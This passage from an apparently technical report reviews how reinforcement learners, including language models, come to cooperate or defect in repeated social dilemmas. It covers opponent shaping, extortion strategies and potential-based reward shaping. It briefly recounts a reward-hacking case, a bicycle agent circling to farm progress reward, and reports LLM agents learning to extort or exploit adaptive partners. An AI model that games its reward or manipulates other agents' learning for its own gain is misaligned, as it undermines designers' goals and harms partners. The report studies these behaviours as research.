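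A designer can set these values directly in a table, but not in a neural network. Bertrand and colleagues suggest first training the agent against a partner that moves at random. In the donation game with γ = 0.6, such an agent learns to defect, and it estimates its return as 3.75 from defecting and 2.75 from cooperating. Both are far above the 0 it will get once its partner also always defects, so it then has a reason to try cooperating. The researchers tested this with a small neural network, which reached win-stay, lose-shift after about 6,000 steps of self-play.

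Self-play also makes the problem much easier. Since both players use the same table and never explore, they always make the same move and change their policy at the same time. They therefore only receive 0 or 2, never the 3 for exploiting the other player or the −1 for cooperating alone, which are the payoffs that make the game a dilemma. If agent A had its own table and switched to cooperation first, it would get −1 and have less reason to cooperate again.

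A second theorem allows some exploration, so the players' moves sometimes differ. If exploration and the learning rate are both small enough, the agents will with high probability reach either win-stay, lose-shift or the alternating policy. In simulations where the agents made their less preferred move 20% of the time, they never learned to cooperate.

Bertrand and colleagues call self-play the main limitation of their analysis. They cite simulations by Barfuss and Meylahn in which two separate learners switched between policies but played win-stay, lose-shift most of the time. Geng and colleagues also gave each agent its own table, in a donation game with b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.999. Their agents started with defection as the preferred move in every situation and consistently learned win-stay, lose-shift. The exploration rate fell from 100% to 1%, so each agent's partner initially cooperated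 half the time. This may have made the agents optimistic in the way the theorem requires.

### Stable policies and a false equilibrium

Geng and colleagues derive a general test for which policies learners can settle on. Suppose all agents follow a set of policies, apart from occasional exploration. The policies are stable if, in every situation an agent could observe, the move its policy prescribes has a strictly higher expected return than any other. Agents whose estimates of these returns are close to correct will then go back to the policies after a small disturbance.

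A small error in an agent's estimates doesn't change which move it prefers. As long as every agent's preferred moves stay the same, each faces a partner with fixed behaviour and so has an ordinary single-agent learning problem, in which Q-learning reduces the remaining error. If a policy prescribes a move that is worse than an alternative, the agent will eventually discover this and abandon the policy. The same test applies to actor–critic learners.

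When agents remember one round and rarely explore, only three policies in the repeated donation game can pass this test if both agents follow them: permanent defection, grim trigger, and win-stay, lose-shift. The test supports part of premise 4, because it shows that learners who reach a stable form of cooperation will tend to keep it. But it doesn't determine which stable policy they will reach.

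Learners can also appear to cooperate without having reached an equilibrium at all. Suppose two Q-learners with no memory play single donation games and start with the same estimates. Geng and colleagues prove that a false equilibrium with frequent cooperation exists if

ε < 1 − √(c/b), which here means ε < 0.42,

where ε is again the probability that an agent moves at random.

The false equilibrium arises because an agent mostly updates the estimate for the move it prefers. While both agents prefer cooperating, they often get 2 each and rarely try defecting. If the estimate for defecting rises above the one for cooperating, both agents switch. They then mostly get 0, so the estimate for defecting quickly falls and they switch back. Each agent's two estimates end up equal, although defecting would earn either agent 1 more in every round.

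With ε = 0.1, the agents prefer cooperating about 97% of the time. With ε = 0.4, they prefer it two-thirds of the time, and above 0.42 only mutual defection remains. To cooperate, they must also start with optimistic estimates, since agents that start with low estimates go straight to defection.

The discount factor doesn't appear in this condition. The agents would cooperate just as often if they cared nothing about the future, so their cooperation isn't evidence that patience produces cooperation. It resembles the high prices among sellers that had stopped exploring. An observer who saw only the agents' rewards couldn't distinguish it from real reciprocity, but freezing one agent's policy and training a new agent against it can reveal the difference. The new agent would learn to defect in the false equilibrium, whereas a patient one would learn to cooperate against win-stay, lose-shift.

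Exploration therefore has opposite effects on the two kinds of cooperation. Agents without memory need an ε above 0.42 to escape the false equilibrium in the donation game, while agents with one round of memory need an ε below about 0.23 for win-stay, lose-shift to be stable at any discount factor. A common compromise is to explore a lot at first and gradually explore less.

### How small batches help

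Geng and colleagues use chance to explain how their agents could leave permanent defection even if it is stable. A learner updates its estimates from a limited number of interactions, called a batch, and a batch may contain unusually good results for cooperating. The random part of each update is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size, so quadrupling the batch size halves it.

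The test used a single stag hunt. Each agent got 4 if both hunted the stag and 1 if both hunted hares. If only one hunted the stag, it got 0 and the other got 2. The agents started out hunting hares and switched to the stag sooner when their batches were smaller. With large batches they kept hunting hares, which is the worse equilibrium.

Noise can also make agents abandon cooperation, so what matters is which switch is more likely. For Q-learners that rarely explore, Geng and colleagues estimate that the rates of switching are roughly

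- exp[ −B(P − S)² / (α(R − S)²) ] from defection to cooperation
- exp[ −B(R − T)² / (α(T − P)²) ] from cooperation to defection.

B is the batch size, α is the learning rate, and R, S, T and P are the four payoffs defined earlier. In this stag hunt with α = 0.1, the first rate is about exp(−0.6B) and the second is exp(−40B). In the long run, the agents therefore cooperate nearly all the time, but with large batches they may never reach that long-run behaviour. Adding ten interactions to each batch makes the switch to cooperation about 500 times rarer.

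Independent learners are more likely to switch to cooperation than to defection whenever cooperation is risk dominant. The same condition helps predict how often people cooperate, although these learners have no beliefs about each other.

Cooperation is easier in the stag hunt than in the repeated donation game, because it needs no memory and no threat of punishment. But the choice between grim trigger and permanent defection has the same structure as a stag hunt, so noise could plausibly help in both games. The language models were trained with batches of 64 or 128 and a very low learning rate, both of which reduce noise. But the experiment didn't vary the batch size, so it can't show whether smaller batches would have helped.

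### Many partners

Cooperation is harder for learners that meet many different partners. Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, placed 32 agents on networks and had each play a donation game with randomly chosen neighbours. Cooperating lowered an agent's own payoff by 1 and raised its partner's by 5, and the discount factor was 0.99. Every agent trained its own neural network by Q-learning and saw only its partner's most recent move, which the partner might have made against another agent.

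In randomly wired networks where agents had an average of more than about six neighbours, most runs ended with every agent defecting. Cooperation survived better in networks where agents had few neighbours and were separated from most of the population by long chains of contacts.

Cooperation is difficult in this experiment both because each agent has many partners that learn separately and because the agents judge one another by the last move alone. As in image scoring, an agent that punishes a defector looks like a defector itself and risks losing later cooperation. The experiment therefore doesn't show that separate learners would fail to cooperate if they had better information about why a partner defected.

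But more information doesn't always help. Son and colleagues let agents choose their partners. When agents saw only one past move, also telling them who each partner was reduced mutual cooperation to below 30% of interactions. Defectors could then seek out agents that always cooperated and avoid those that retaliated. When agents saw five or ten past moves, mutual cooperation recovered to more than half of interactions.

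### What decides the outcome

The experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Agents | Memory | Starting point | Partner | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bertrand and colleagues' Q-learners | Last round | Permanent defection, optimistic estimates | Itself | Win-stay, lose-shift |
| Geng and colleagues' Q-learners, repeated game | Last round | Permanent defection, much exploration | One separate learner | Win-stay, lose-shift |
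| Geng and colleagues' Q-learners, single games | None | Optimistic estimates | A learner with the same estimates | False equilibrium |
| Son and colleagues' Q-learners | Partner's last move | New neural networks | Many separate learners | Mostly defection in dense networks |
| Language models | Earlier rounds | Some cooperation | Itself | Greedy play |

Memory is necessary for genuine cooperation in a donation game whose payoffs never change, because an agent that can't respond to defection can't deter it. But memory isn't sufficient, since the language models could see earlier rounds and still learned to defect.

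A further requirement is that the partner already responds to what the agent does. Suppose an agent's partner is more likely to cooperate after the agent has cooperated than after it has defected, and the difference between the two probabilities is d. Cooperating costs the agent 1 now and raises its expected reward in the next round by 3d, so it is worthwhile if

3γd > 1, which means d > 1/(3γ).

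For cooperation to yield an independent learner more reward than defection at γ = 0.9, its partner must be at least 37 percentage points more likely to cooperate after the learner cooperates than after it defects. If the partner cooperates often but hardly reacts to what the learner does, the learner will end up defecting. This could explain why the language models' early cooperation disappeared. When a model starts out cooperating but doesn't reciprocate, its partner learns to defect, and once both defect, neither has a reason to stop.

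Starting values matter because they can carry learners past this point. Optimistic Q-learners try cooperating after mutual defection, before cooperation has earned them anything, because defecting returns less than they initially estimated. Policy-gradient learners have no such untested estimates. They make a move more probable only after it has led to better returns than expected, so they can get stuck once they have almost stopped cooperating.

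Policy-gradient methods can also lead to cooperation. Geng and colleagues had actor–critic learners choose among 100 complete strategies instead of single moves. Each strategy gave one probability of cooperating after the partner cooperated and another after the partner defected, and all the strategies were equally common in the population at the start. Defection spread first, then tit-for-tat, then a more forgiving version of tit-for-tat, and cooperation eventually stayed close to 100%. These learners compared the long-run payoffs of whole strategies, and some of the strategies they met already rewarded cooperation. The language models, by contrast, had to discover reciprocity one move at a time, against a partner that was learning to defect.

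Exploration and self-play affect whether the learners can switch to cooperation together. With self-play and little exploration, both agents switch at once, so neither gets the low payoff from cooperating alone. Separate learners can still learn to cooperate, as in Geng and colleagues' simulations, but they must be patient enough, and it helps if they occasionally cooperate at the same time by chance.

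Premise 4 is therefore false as a general claim about agents that learn from reward, though it holds for some learners under favourable conditions. A designer who trains both agents can choose their memory, starting values and exploration to make cooperation likely. If the agents have different owners, each designer controls only one agent. An independent learner also can't deliberately teach its partner to cooperate, because it treats the partner's behaviour as part of the environment that its own choices can't change.

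## Self-interested agents that anticipate each other's learning

Opponent shaping is a family of methods for training agents to influence what other agents learn. These learning-aware agents still pursue their own returns, but they account for how their behaviour will change the other agents' next updates. Researchers call any other agent an "opponent", even a cooperative one.

### What an independent learner leaves out

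Suppose A and B play the repeated donation game with γ = 0.9. B cooperates with the same probability q in every round. A cooperates with probability p in the first round and after B defected, and with probability p + d after B cooperated, so d measures how strongly A reciprocates. Their average payoffs are:

- A gets 3q − p − γdq
- B gets 3p + 3γdq − q

An independent learner in A's position treats q as fixed. Raising p or d then only reduces its reward, so A lowers both until it always defects. B has a reason to raise q only while d is above 0.37, so B ends up defecting too.

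A's calculation omits the effect of d on B's next update. If B changes q by η(3γd − 1), where η is the size of its learning step, a higher d makes B cooperate more. Starting from d = 0, each unit of d adds 2.7η to B's next q, and each unit of q is worth 3 to A. A therefore gains 8.1η per unit of d and directly loses 0.9q. If q is 0.1, A benefits from reciprocating more whenever η is above about 0.011.

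B's step doesn't depend on p, so A still has no reason to cooperate unconditionally. A learns to reward cooperation because it anticipates B's learning, and this deters defection in a repeated game. In a single donation game, A can't react to B's move, so it can't teach B to cooperate and defects as before.

### LOLA

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, turned this idea into a general learning rule, known as LOLA. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters of the two agents' policies and V₁ and V₂ are their returns, agent 1 moves its parameters in the direction

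∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η (∂V₁/∂θ₂) (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)

An independent learner uses only the first term. In the added term, ∂V₁/∂θ₂ measures how agent 1's return depends on agent 2's policy, and ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂ measures how agent 1's policy changes the direction of agent 2's next step.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with γ = 0.96 and agents that remember one round. If we add 2 to each of their payoffs, the game is a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, in which full cooperation gives each player 1. The average payoffs per round are then:

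| Agent | Partner | Agent's payoff | Partner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent learner | Independent learner | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| LOLA | Independent learner | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| LOLA | LOLA | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| LOLA that expects its partner to use LOLA | LOLA | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Pairs of LOLA agents usually learned tit-for-tat. A self-interested owner choosing between the two basic methods would choose LOLA whichever one the partner used. Anticipating a further level of learning gave no advantage against LOLA, but the comparison covers only three learning rules, and Foerster and colleagues leave open whether a more thorough search could find a way to exploit LOLA.

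LOLA needs the partner's parameters, which a competitor would normally keep private. Foerster and colleagues also had agents estimate the parameters from behaviour in the Coin Game, where an agent gets 1 point for taking any coin, but its partner loses 2 if the coin is the partner's colour. LOLA agents took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time when they had access to the parameters and about 60% when they had to estimate them. Independent learners took coins regardless of colour.

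LOLA assumes that its partner is an independent learner, which is false when both agents use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in return. LOLA can also move agents away from outcomes that would otherwise be stable.

### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, replaced predicting the partner's update with the simpler assumption that the more valuable a move is to the partner, the more often the partner will choose it. An agent can then encourage a move by rewarding the partner for it later.

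The method relies on advantages. An agent's advantage at step t is how much better the players' moves turned out for it than it expected on average. Let xₜ be the agent's own advantage and yₜ its partner's. An ordinary policy-gradient method makes the agent's move more probable if xₜ is positive. Advantage Alignment replaces xₜ with

xₜ + βγ yₜ Σₖ γᵗ⁻ᵏ xₖ, where k runs over the steps before t.

- **The sum** measures how well the interaction has gone for the agent so far, with more weight on recent steps.
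- **The partner's advantage yₜ** measures whether the current moves benefit the partner.
- **The constant β** sets how strongly the agent expects its partner to respond to incentives.

The product reinforces moves that help the partner if the interaction has gone well, and moves that hurt the partner if it has gone badly.

Suppose both players of the donation game have been cooperating at random half the time, so that each expects 1 per round, and γ = 0.9. In the second round, averaging over B's move, cooperating has an advantage of −0.5 for A and +1.5 for B. The update to A's probability of cooperating then depends on the first round:

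| First round | A's advantage in that round | Weight on cooperating in the second round |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 1 | −0.5 + 1.2β |
| Only B cooperated | 2 | −0.5 + 2.4β |
| Neither cooperated | −1 | −0.5 − 1.2β |
| Only A cooperated | −2 | −0.5 − 2.4β |

With β = 0, A is an independent learner and learns to defect in all four cases. With β above about 0.41, it learns tit-for-tat, cooperating after B cooperated and defecting after B defected. Duque and colleagues found that their trained agents played much like this in 16-round games.

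They also proved that LOLA's added term has a similar form, a product of the two agents' advantages. Another theorem shows that the added term in Advantage Alignment is zero at any Nash equilibrium, so the method doesn't move agents away from an equilibrium they have already reached, even if that equilibrium is permanent defection.

### Language models trained with Advantage Alignment

LOLA's computational requirements grow with the square of the number of parameters, so it is impractical for language models. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* instead applied Advantage Alignment to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, in the three games where ordinary training had led to greedy play. The last column shows how much of the gap between greedy play and full cooperation the agents closed.

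| Game | Greedy pair | Advantage Alignment pair | Cooperative pair | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 2.96 | 3 | 98% |
| Split without communication | 82.5 | 109.8 | 127.5 | 61% |
| Trust-and-Split | 27.5 | 41.6 | 50 | 63% |

The researchers describe the result in the second game as 86% of the maximum, but greedy agents already get 65%. Two of the eight training runs failed completely, ending in greedy play.

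The trained agents defended themselves well against greedy partners. In Split without communication, they got 82.0 and the greedy agent got 86.5, while an agent that always cooperated got 68.3 and its partner got 141.7. In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents got 26.2 and their partners got 30.0, while agents trained on the pair's total reward got 17.5 and their partners got 50.6.

As a harder test, the researchers froze the Advantage Alignment agents in Trust-and-Split and trained a new model against them on its own reward, to see whether it would learn to exploit them. It learned to cooperate, as one would expect against a partner that reciprocates, whereas a model trained the same way against GPT-OSS-120B had learned to exploit it.

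The method worked less well outside these conditions. Without a store of older versions to play against, the agents fell back to greedy play in the version of Split without communication. When the researchers used the same settings to train a different model, Olmo 3 7B, its outputs became malformed in all three runs.

### Extortion

The trained agents also took advantage of partners that always cooperated, scoring 134 to their partners' 102.7 in Split without communication. An agent that shapes its partner to increase its own return has no reason to stop when their returns are equal.

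In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered a precise form of this kind of pressure. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains that in a long prisoner's dilemma, a player who remembers only the last round can enforce a linear relationship between the two players' payoffs, whatever the other player does. With an extortion strategy, the player enforces a relationship in which their own payoff is never lower than the other player's and can be higher.

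In the donation game, A can extort B by never cooperating after B defected and cooperating with probability d after B cooperated. Ignoring discounting, if B cooperates in a fraction q of rounds, A cooperates in a fraction dq, so A averages (3 − d)q and B averages (3d − 1)q. With d = 0.6, these are 2.4q and 0.8q. B can raise its own payoff only by cooperating more, and A always gets three times as much as B. With d = 1, the payoffs are equal and the strategy is tit-for-tat. *The evolutionary extortion game of multiple groups in hypernetworks* also describes tit-for-tat as the limiting case of extortion.

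Extortion works only on a partner that adapts to it. If two players with d = 0.6 meet and neither changes its policy, each responds to only 60% of the other's cooperation, so cooperation dies out and both get 0. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* notes that extortion is evolutionarily unstable, even though it is powerful against individual opponents.

### How extortion can turn into cooperation

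*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi et al., 2024) uses extortion to explain why learning-aware agents cooperate. These agents observe a long series of games, and their partner, an independent learner, updates its policy between games. The learning-aware agents maximise total reward over the series, so they can give up some reward in early games to influence how the partner plays later. The researchers studied this in the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1 and identified three steps.

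**Learning-aware agents extort independent learners.** Even an agent that starts out always defecting learns that it can get more reward by teaching its partner to cooperate. In simulations with neural networks, the agents first got their partners to cooperate, then exploited them towards the end of the series.

**Two extortioners push each other towards cooperation.** Suppose both players use d = 0.6 in this report's version of the game, with γ = 0.9. Cooperating once more lowers a player's reward by 1 now, but its partner's response in the next round is worth 1.62. Each player therefore has a reason to cooperate more than its extortion policy prescribes, and as both do so, the unequal demands disappear.

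**For cooperation to emerge, the population must contain both independent learners and learning-aware agents.** Playing against independent learners gives a learning-aware agent a reason to switch from defection to extortion, and playing against other learning-aware agents gives it a reason to switch from extortion to cooperation. Mixed populations learned to cooperate, but populations of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection. In those populations, no agent sees its partners learn, so none discovers that reciprocity can change a partner's behaviour.

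This account also explains when LOLA works. LOLA calculates how an independent learner would change if it started from the partner's current policy. If LOLA looks only a few steps ahead, the imagined learner still resembles the real partner, which may be an extortioner, so both pressures are present. When Meulemans and colleagues made LOLA look 20 steps ahead, only the pressure to extort remained. The two agents got low rewards against each other, but a newly trained independent learner accepted an unfair split from the same policy.

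Their own method doesn't need access to the partner's parameters or learning rule. It must account for the partner learning from many games at once, so that one move in one game can slightly change how the partner plays in all later games. Methods that ignored this effect gave too much weight to the current game, and the agents they trained defected.

The method also worked in a two-player version of *Clean Up* in which agents can temporarily freeze each other. Learning-aware agents shared the cleaning more equally and froze each other less often than agents trained by earlier methods. Learning-aware agents got independent learners to do more of the cleaning, but those learners still earned more than they did with partners trained by other methods.

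### Cooperation from a varied set of partners

Weis and colleagues found that agents can learn to cooperate in this way without a special learning rule. They trained neural-network agents that take the full history of a game as input, which lets them adapt to a partner during the game without changing their parameters.

Each game was a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, repeated for 100 rounds. The agents played half their games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy. Each fixed strategy had five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents weren't told which kind of partner they faced, so they had to infer it from the partner's moves.

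The researchers tested two learning methods. One was a standard actor–critic method that treats other agents as part of the environment. The other trained a network to predict how the game would continue and used simulated continuations of 15 rounds to choose better moves. With both methods, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other.

Weis and colleagues then changed the training in two ways, one at a time:

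- **No fixed strategies.** The agents trained only against another learning agent.
- **Identified partners.** The agents still met both kinds of partner, but were told a fixed strategy's exact probabilities or that the partner was another learner.

In both cases the agents ended up defecting, so varied partners alone were not enough. The agents also needed a reason to infer how a partner behaves and adapt to it during the game.

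To find out why this leads to cooperation, the researchers trained the agents in stages. An agent trained only against fixed strategies learned to find a good response to each within a single game. The researchers then froze this agent's parameters and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the first by exploiting its tendency to adapt. Finally, they trained two of these extortioners against each other, and both became more cooperative. An agent in the mixed population plays both of Meulemans and colleagues' roles. It adapts quickly within a game, which makes it vulnerable to extortion, and its parameters change slowly over many games, which lets it learn to extort others.

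This result weakens the case against independent learners, because the actor–critic agents learned independently and the population they trained in determined whether they cooperated. Language models also adapt to their input and are trained on varied human behaviour, so Weis and colleagues suggest that similar training could make them cooperate. But training a model mainly against copies of itself is closer to the condition in which the agents defected.

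The cooperation was less stable than the main result suggests. In the staged experiment, some pairs of actor–critic extortioners moved towards cooperation and then returned to defection. Every game lasted exactly 100 rounds. The researchers say their small networks behave roughly as if the game were endless, but a more capable agent might learn when it ends.

### Agents that reciprocate

Another approach is to build reciprocity into the agent. Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, designed agents called Reciprocators that keep a running account with their partner. The account rises when the partner's move gives the Reciprocator a higher return than expected, and falls when the Reciprocator does the same for its partner. At each step, the Reciprocator gets an extra reward equal to the balance multiplied by the effect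 of its own move on the partner.

Suppose both players of the donation game usually cooperate half the time. Counting only immediate rewards, cooperating then gives the other player 1.5 more than expected, and defecting gives it 1.5 less. If the partner cooperates while the Reciprocator defects, the balance becomes 1.5 + 1.5 = 3. In the next round, the Reciprocator's added reward is 4.5 for cooperating and −4.5 for defecting. If the partner had defected while the Reciprocator cooperated, the signs would be reversed.

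Zhou and colleagues tested Reciprocators in a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives about −1 and mutual defection about −2. Two independent learners got −1.98 each. When an independent learner faced a Reciprocator instead, both agents got close to −1. The Reciprocator got −1.06, almost as good as the −0.98 for M-FOS, a method that learns to shape other agents over many complete training runs.

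The account measures only departures from expected behaviour, which can make cooperation unstable. In one run, an independent learner cooperated so predictably that the Reciprocator stopped crediting it and began to exploit it. The learner then defected more often, the added reward grew again, and both returned to cooperation before the cycle repeated.

Reciprocators need to observe their partner's rewards. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, remove this requirement by having an agent estimate its partner's value from its own value function. The agent predicts its partner's move, swaps the two players' moves, and calculates what the result would be worth to itself. It adds α times this estimate to its own value in its cooperative mode and subtracts a multiple of the estimate in its punishing mode.

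In a single donation game, cooperating lowers the agent's own value by 1 and raises its estimate of the partner's value by 3. In cooperative mode, it therefore cooperates if α is above 1/3, provided it doesn't expect its choice to change the partner's move.

Morri and colleagues used payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, which are the payoffs of the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, with 1 added to each. With that 1 subtracted, an agent that stayed in cooperative mode averaged about −0.3 against an independent learner, which got about 2.7. They then let the agent switch to punishing mode for a fixed number of rounds whenever its partner's moves had lowered its payoff too much. The pair's total rose to 3.99 out of 4, even when both agents were learning at the same time.

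Swapping places works only if the two players' situations are similar enough. The method still worked when Morri and colleagues gave the players different payoffs but kept the game's structure. But a seller that valued outcomes as if its customer were also a seller would probably misjudge what the customer wanted.

### Whether this is still self-interest

LOLA and the method of Meulemans and colleagues keep the self-interested objective and change only which consequences of its behaviour an agent considers. Advantage Alignment includes the partner's advantage in its update, but Duque and colleagues derive this term from the agent's own return, as a way to influence the partner.

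An agent passes the earlier test for self-interest if it defects in a single donation game with a stranger. LOLA agents learn to defect because LOLA's added term is zero when neither player can respond to the other. Advantage Alignment agents do too, because their added term is zero when there are no earlier rounds. A Reciprocator also defects, because its balance starts at zero. An agent using Reciprocal Q-Augmentation in cooperative mode with α above 1/3 cooperates, so it is not self-interested, although it observes only its own reward.

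Reciprocators also differ from self-interested agents in the last round of a repeated game. A Reciprocator with a large positive balance will cooperate even if it knows the game is about to end, because it gets added reward for repaying its partner. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the objection that giving both agents this reward turns the dilemma into a cooperative game. They reply that the reward encourages agents to influence each other and doesn't reward cooperation for its own sake. That is true, but the agents still maximise a shaped reward.

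Advantage Alignment can also teach an agent to repay its partner in the last round. A partner that expects repayment has a reason to cooperate earlier, so a policy of repaying can increase the agent's return over the whole game. But an agent that could reconsider in the last round would defect, for the same reason that some threats are not credible. The policy therefore works only if the agent cannot change its mind during the game.

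A self-interested owner might still choose any of these agents. For example, an owner whose agent will face an independent learner does better with a Reciprocator than with another independent learner.

### Larger groups and private rewards

Almost all this evidence comes from two-player games. Morri and colleagues chose them because a player can tell who defected and punish only that player. In a larger group, an agent that punishes a defector by no longer contributing to a common pool also hurts those who contributed, and they may respond by defecting.

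The main exception is a test by Duque and colleagues with seven agents that harvest apples, which stop growing back if the agents pick too many. Five copies of an Advantage Alignment agent shared the orchard with two agents that exploited it. The five averaged 1.63 on a scale where 0 is the score of a random agent and 1 is that of a strong self-interested one. The best alternative method scored 0.94. The researchers selected the best of ten trained agents for this test, so the result shows that the method can work in a group, but not how reliably.

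Advantage Alignment also needs the other agents' advantages, but only during training. A company that trains both agents can supply them, but competing companies may not want to reveal what their agents are rewarded for. The methods of Meulemans et al., Weis et al. and Morri et al. don't need other agents' advantages. But the first two need a mixed population, which someone has to provide, and a developer who trains only one agent can't ensure that other developers' agents have learned from similar partners.

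### Shaping that ends in exploitation

Cooperation emerged in these experiments mainly when both agents could influence each other. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) studied what happens when only one language model can do so. Both agents were copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small model. One updated its parameters after every 20-round game. The other, called the shaper, updated only after five games and saw a running count of earlier outcomes, so it could learn how its behaviour affected its partner's training.

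In the prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners ended up defecting against each other, while the shaper led its partner into an outcome the shaper could exploit. The shaper also exploited its partner in matching pennies, a zero-sum game, and in chicken, where each player wants the other to give way. In a stag hunt and a more cooperative version of the prisoner's dilemma, the same method improved the pair's results. The shaper taught its partner different behaviour depending on which outcome gave the shaper the most reward.

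Opponent shaping can therefore get self-interested agents out of mutual defection, but it doesn't guarantee a fair share to an agent that can only adapt. One defence is to refuse unequal terms, and *Outlearning extortioners* argues that such "unbending" strategies can promote fairness and cooperation. In the donation game, an extortioner with d = 0.6 gets 2.4 per round from a partner that gives in and nothing from one that always defects in response. If the partner cooperates only when the extortioner returns nearly all of its cooperation, a self-interested extortioner that can learn this does better by accepting close to 2. But until the extortioner learns, the partner forgoes the 0.8 per round it would get by giving in, and an independent learner would give in before then.

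## Reward shaping that leaves the incentives unchanged

Opponent shaping changes how agents learn, but a designer can also keep an ordinary learning method and change the reward. Reward shaping adds terms to an agent's game reward during training, and was originally intended to speed up learning. In a football game, for example, players get a reward only when someone scores, so an agent must play many games to find out which earlier moves helped. A small reward for useful steps along the way gives it quicker feedback.

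An agent may pursue the added reward instead of the goal. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, recounts the standard example. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a target and rewarded it for progress. It learned to ride in circles and collect that reward repeatedly. A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell showed how to add rewards without creating such loopholes.

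### The potential-based form

Their method gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the game moves from state s to state s′, the agent's shaped reward is its game reward plus

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

An agent therefore gets a bonus for reaching a state with a high potential and pays it back on leaving. Over a whole game, the discounted sum of the added terms is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

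In the discounted sum of the shaping rewards over T steps, every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel. The sum is therefore γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_0), and its first term shrinks to zero as T grows if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded.

Shaping thus changes an agent's return by −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the game starts. If one policy earns the agent 0.5 more than another against given partners, it still earns 0.5 more after shaping. The best responses are therefore the same, and so are the Nash equilibria. The same argument holds from any later state, so the subgame-perfect equilibria don't change either, and a threat that wasn't credible before shaping still isn't.

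### A bonus for mutual cooperation

Suppose a designer wants to encourage cooperation in the repeated donation game and gives a potential of 10 to the state "both cooperated last round" and 0 to every other state, including the start. The agents have a γ of 0.3, just below the 1/3 that grim trigger requires. The added terms are then:

- +3 when the players start cooperating together (0.3 × 10)
- −7 in each further round of mutual cooperation (3 − 10)
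- −10 when mutual cooperation ends.

If B follows grim trigger, A can expect the following:

| A's policy | Game reward | Shaped reward | Return, with or without shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2, 2, 2, 2, … | 5, −5, −5, −5, … | 2.86 |
| Cooperate once, then defect | 2, 3, 0, 0, … | 5, −7, 0, 0, … | 2.90 |
| Always defect | 3, 0, 0, 0, … | 3, 0, 0, 0, … | 3.00 |

In the first round, cooperating now gets A 5 and defecting gets it 3. But deductions in later rounds cancel the bonus exactly, so A still does best by defecting. A larger potential wouldn't help, because it would increase the deductions in the same proportion. If A's γ was too low for cooperation before shaping, it is still too low.

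### The theorem and its conditions

Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, studied Markov games with any number of players, whose rewards may be related in any way. They proved that the shaped game has the same Nash equilibria as the original if every player's added term has the potential-based form, and each player can have its own potential. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, had already proved that this form is sufficient to preserve the equilibria, and noted that the result holds however many of the agents have shaped rewards.

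Lu and colleagues also proved that the potential-based form is necessary, but in a limited sense. An added term without this form may change the equilibria of some game. They prove this by constructing a game in which a player can reach the last state directly or through a detour. Suppose the shaping adds 1 more to the reward along the detour than along the direct route. If the direct route originally gives 0.5 more reward, the player should take it, but after shaping the detour gives 0.5 more.

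Other kinds of bonus can still leave each player's best choice unchanged in some games. For example, if each player in a single donation game gets an extra 0.5 for cooperating, defecting is still better by 0.5. The theorem matters most to a designer who doesn't know the game's rewards and transitions in advance, and so can't check whether a particular bonus is harmless.

Shaping leaves the incentives unchanged only if the shaping term uses the same γ as the learner. If it uses a larger number g, the potentials no longer cancel, and the agent in effect keeps a bonus of (g − γ)Φ(s) each time it reaches state s. *SAT-MARL* (2020) reports using 1.0 for shaping and 0.95 for learning in most experiments, with a negligible practical effect. The effect could be large in the donation game. With those numbers, a potential of 10 on mutual cooperation leaves a bonus of 0.5 per round. If the potential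 is above 20, the bonus exceeds the cost of cooperating, and each player should cooperate with a partner who always cooperates, even without the threat of punishment. When players have different discount factors, each player's shaping term must use that player's own γ.

The other condition applies to games that end. The final state must have a potential of 0, because the agent never leaves it and so the shaping never subtracts the bonus for reaching it. Suppose the players meet only once, and the designer gives the final state "both cooperated" a potential of 10. With γ = 0.3, mutual cooperation then gives each player 5, while defecting against a cooperator gives 3. This turns the donation game into a stag hunt, in which mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. With the final potential set to 0, defection is strictly dominant, as it was before shaping.

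### What shaping can change

Potential-based shaping can still affect which equilibrium learners reach. Wiewiora proved in 2003 that for a single Q-learner, shaping with a fixed potential Φ has the same effect on behaviour as adding Φ(s) to the agent's starting estimates for every action in each state s. Devlin and Kudenko extended this result to several learners. The equivalence holds for agents that choose actions by comparing their estimates, as Q-learners usually do.

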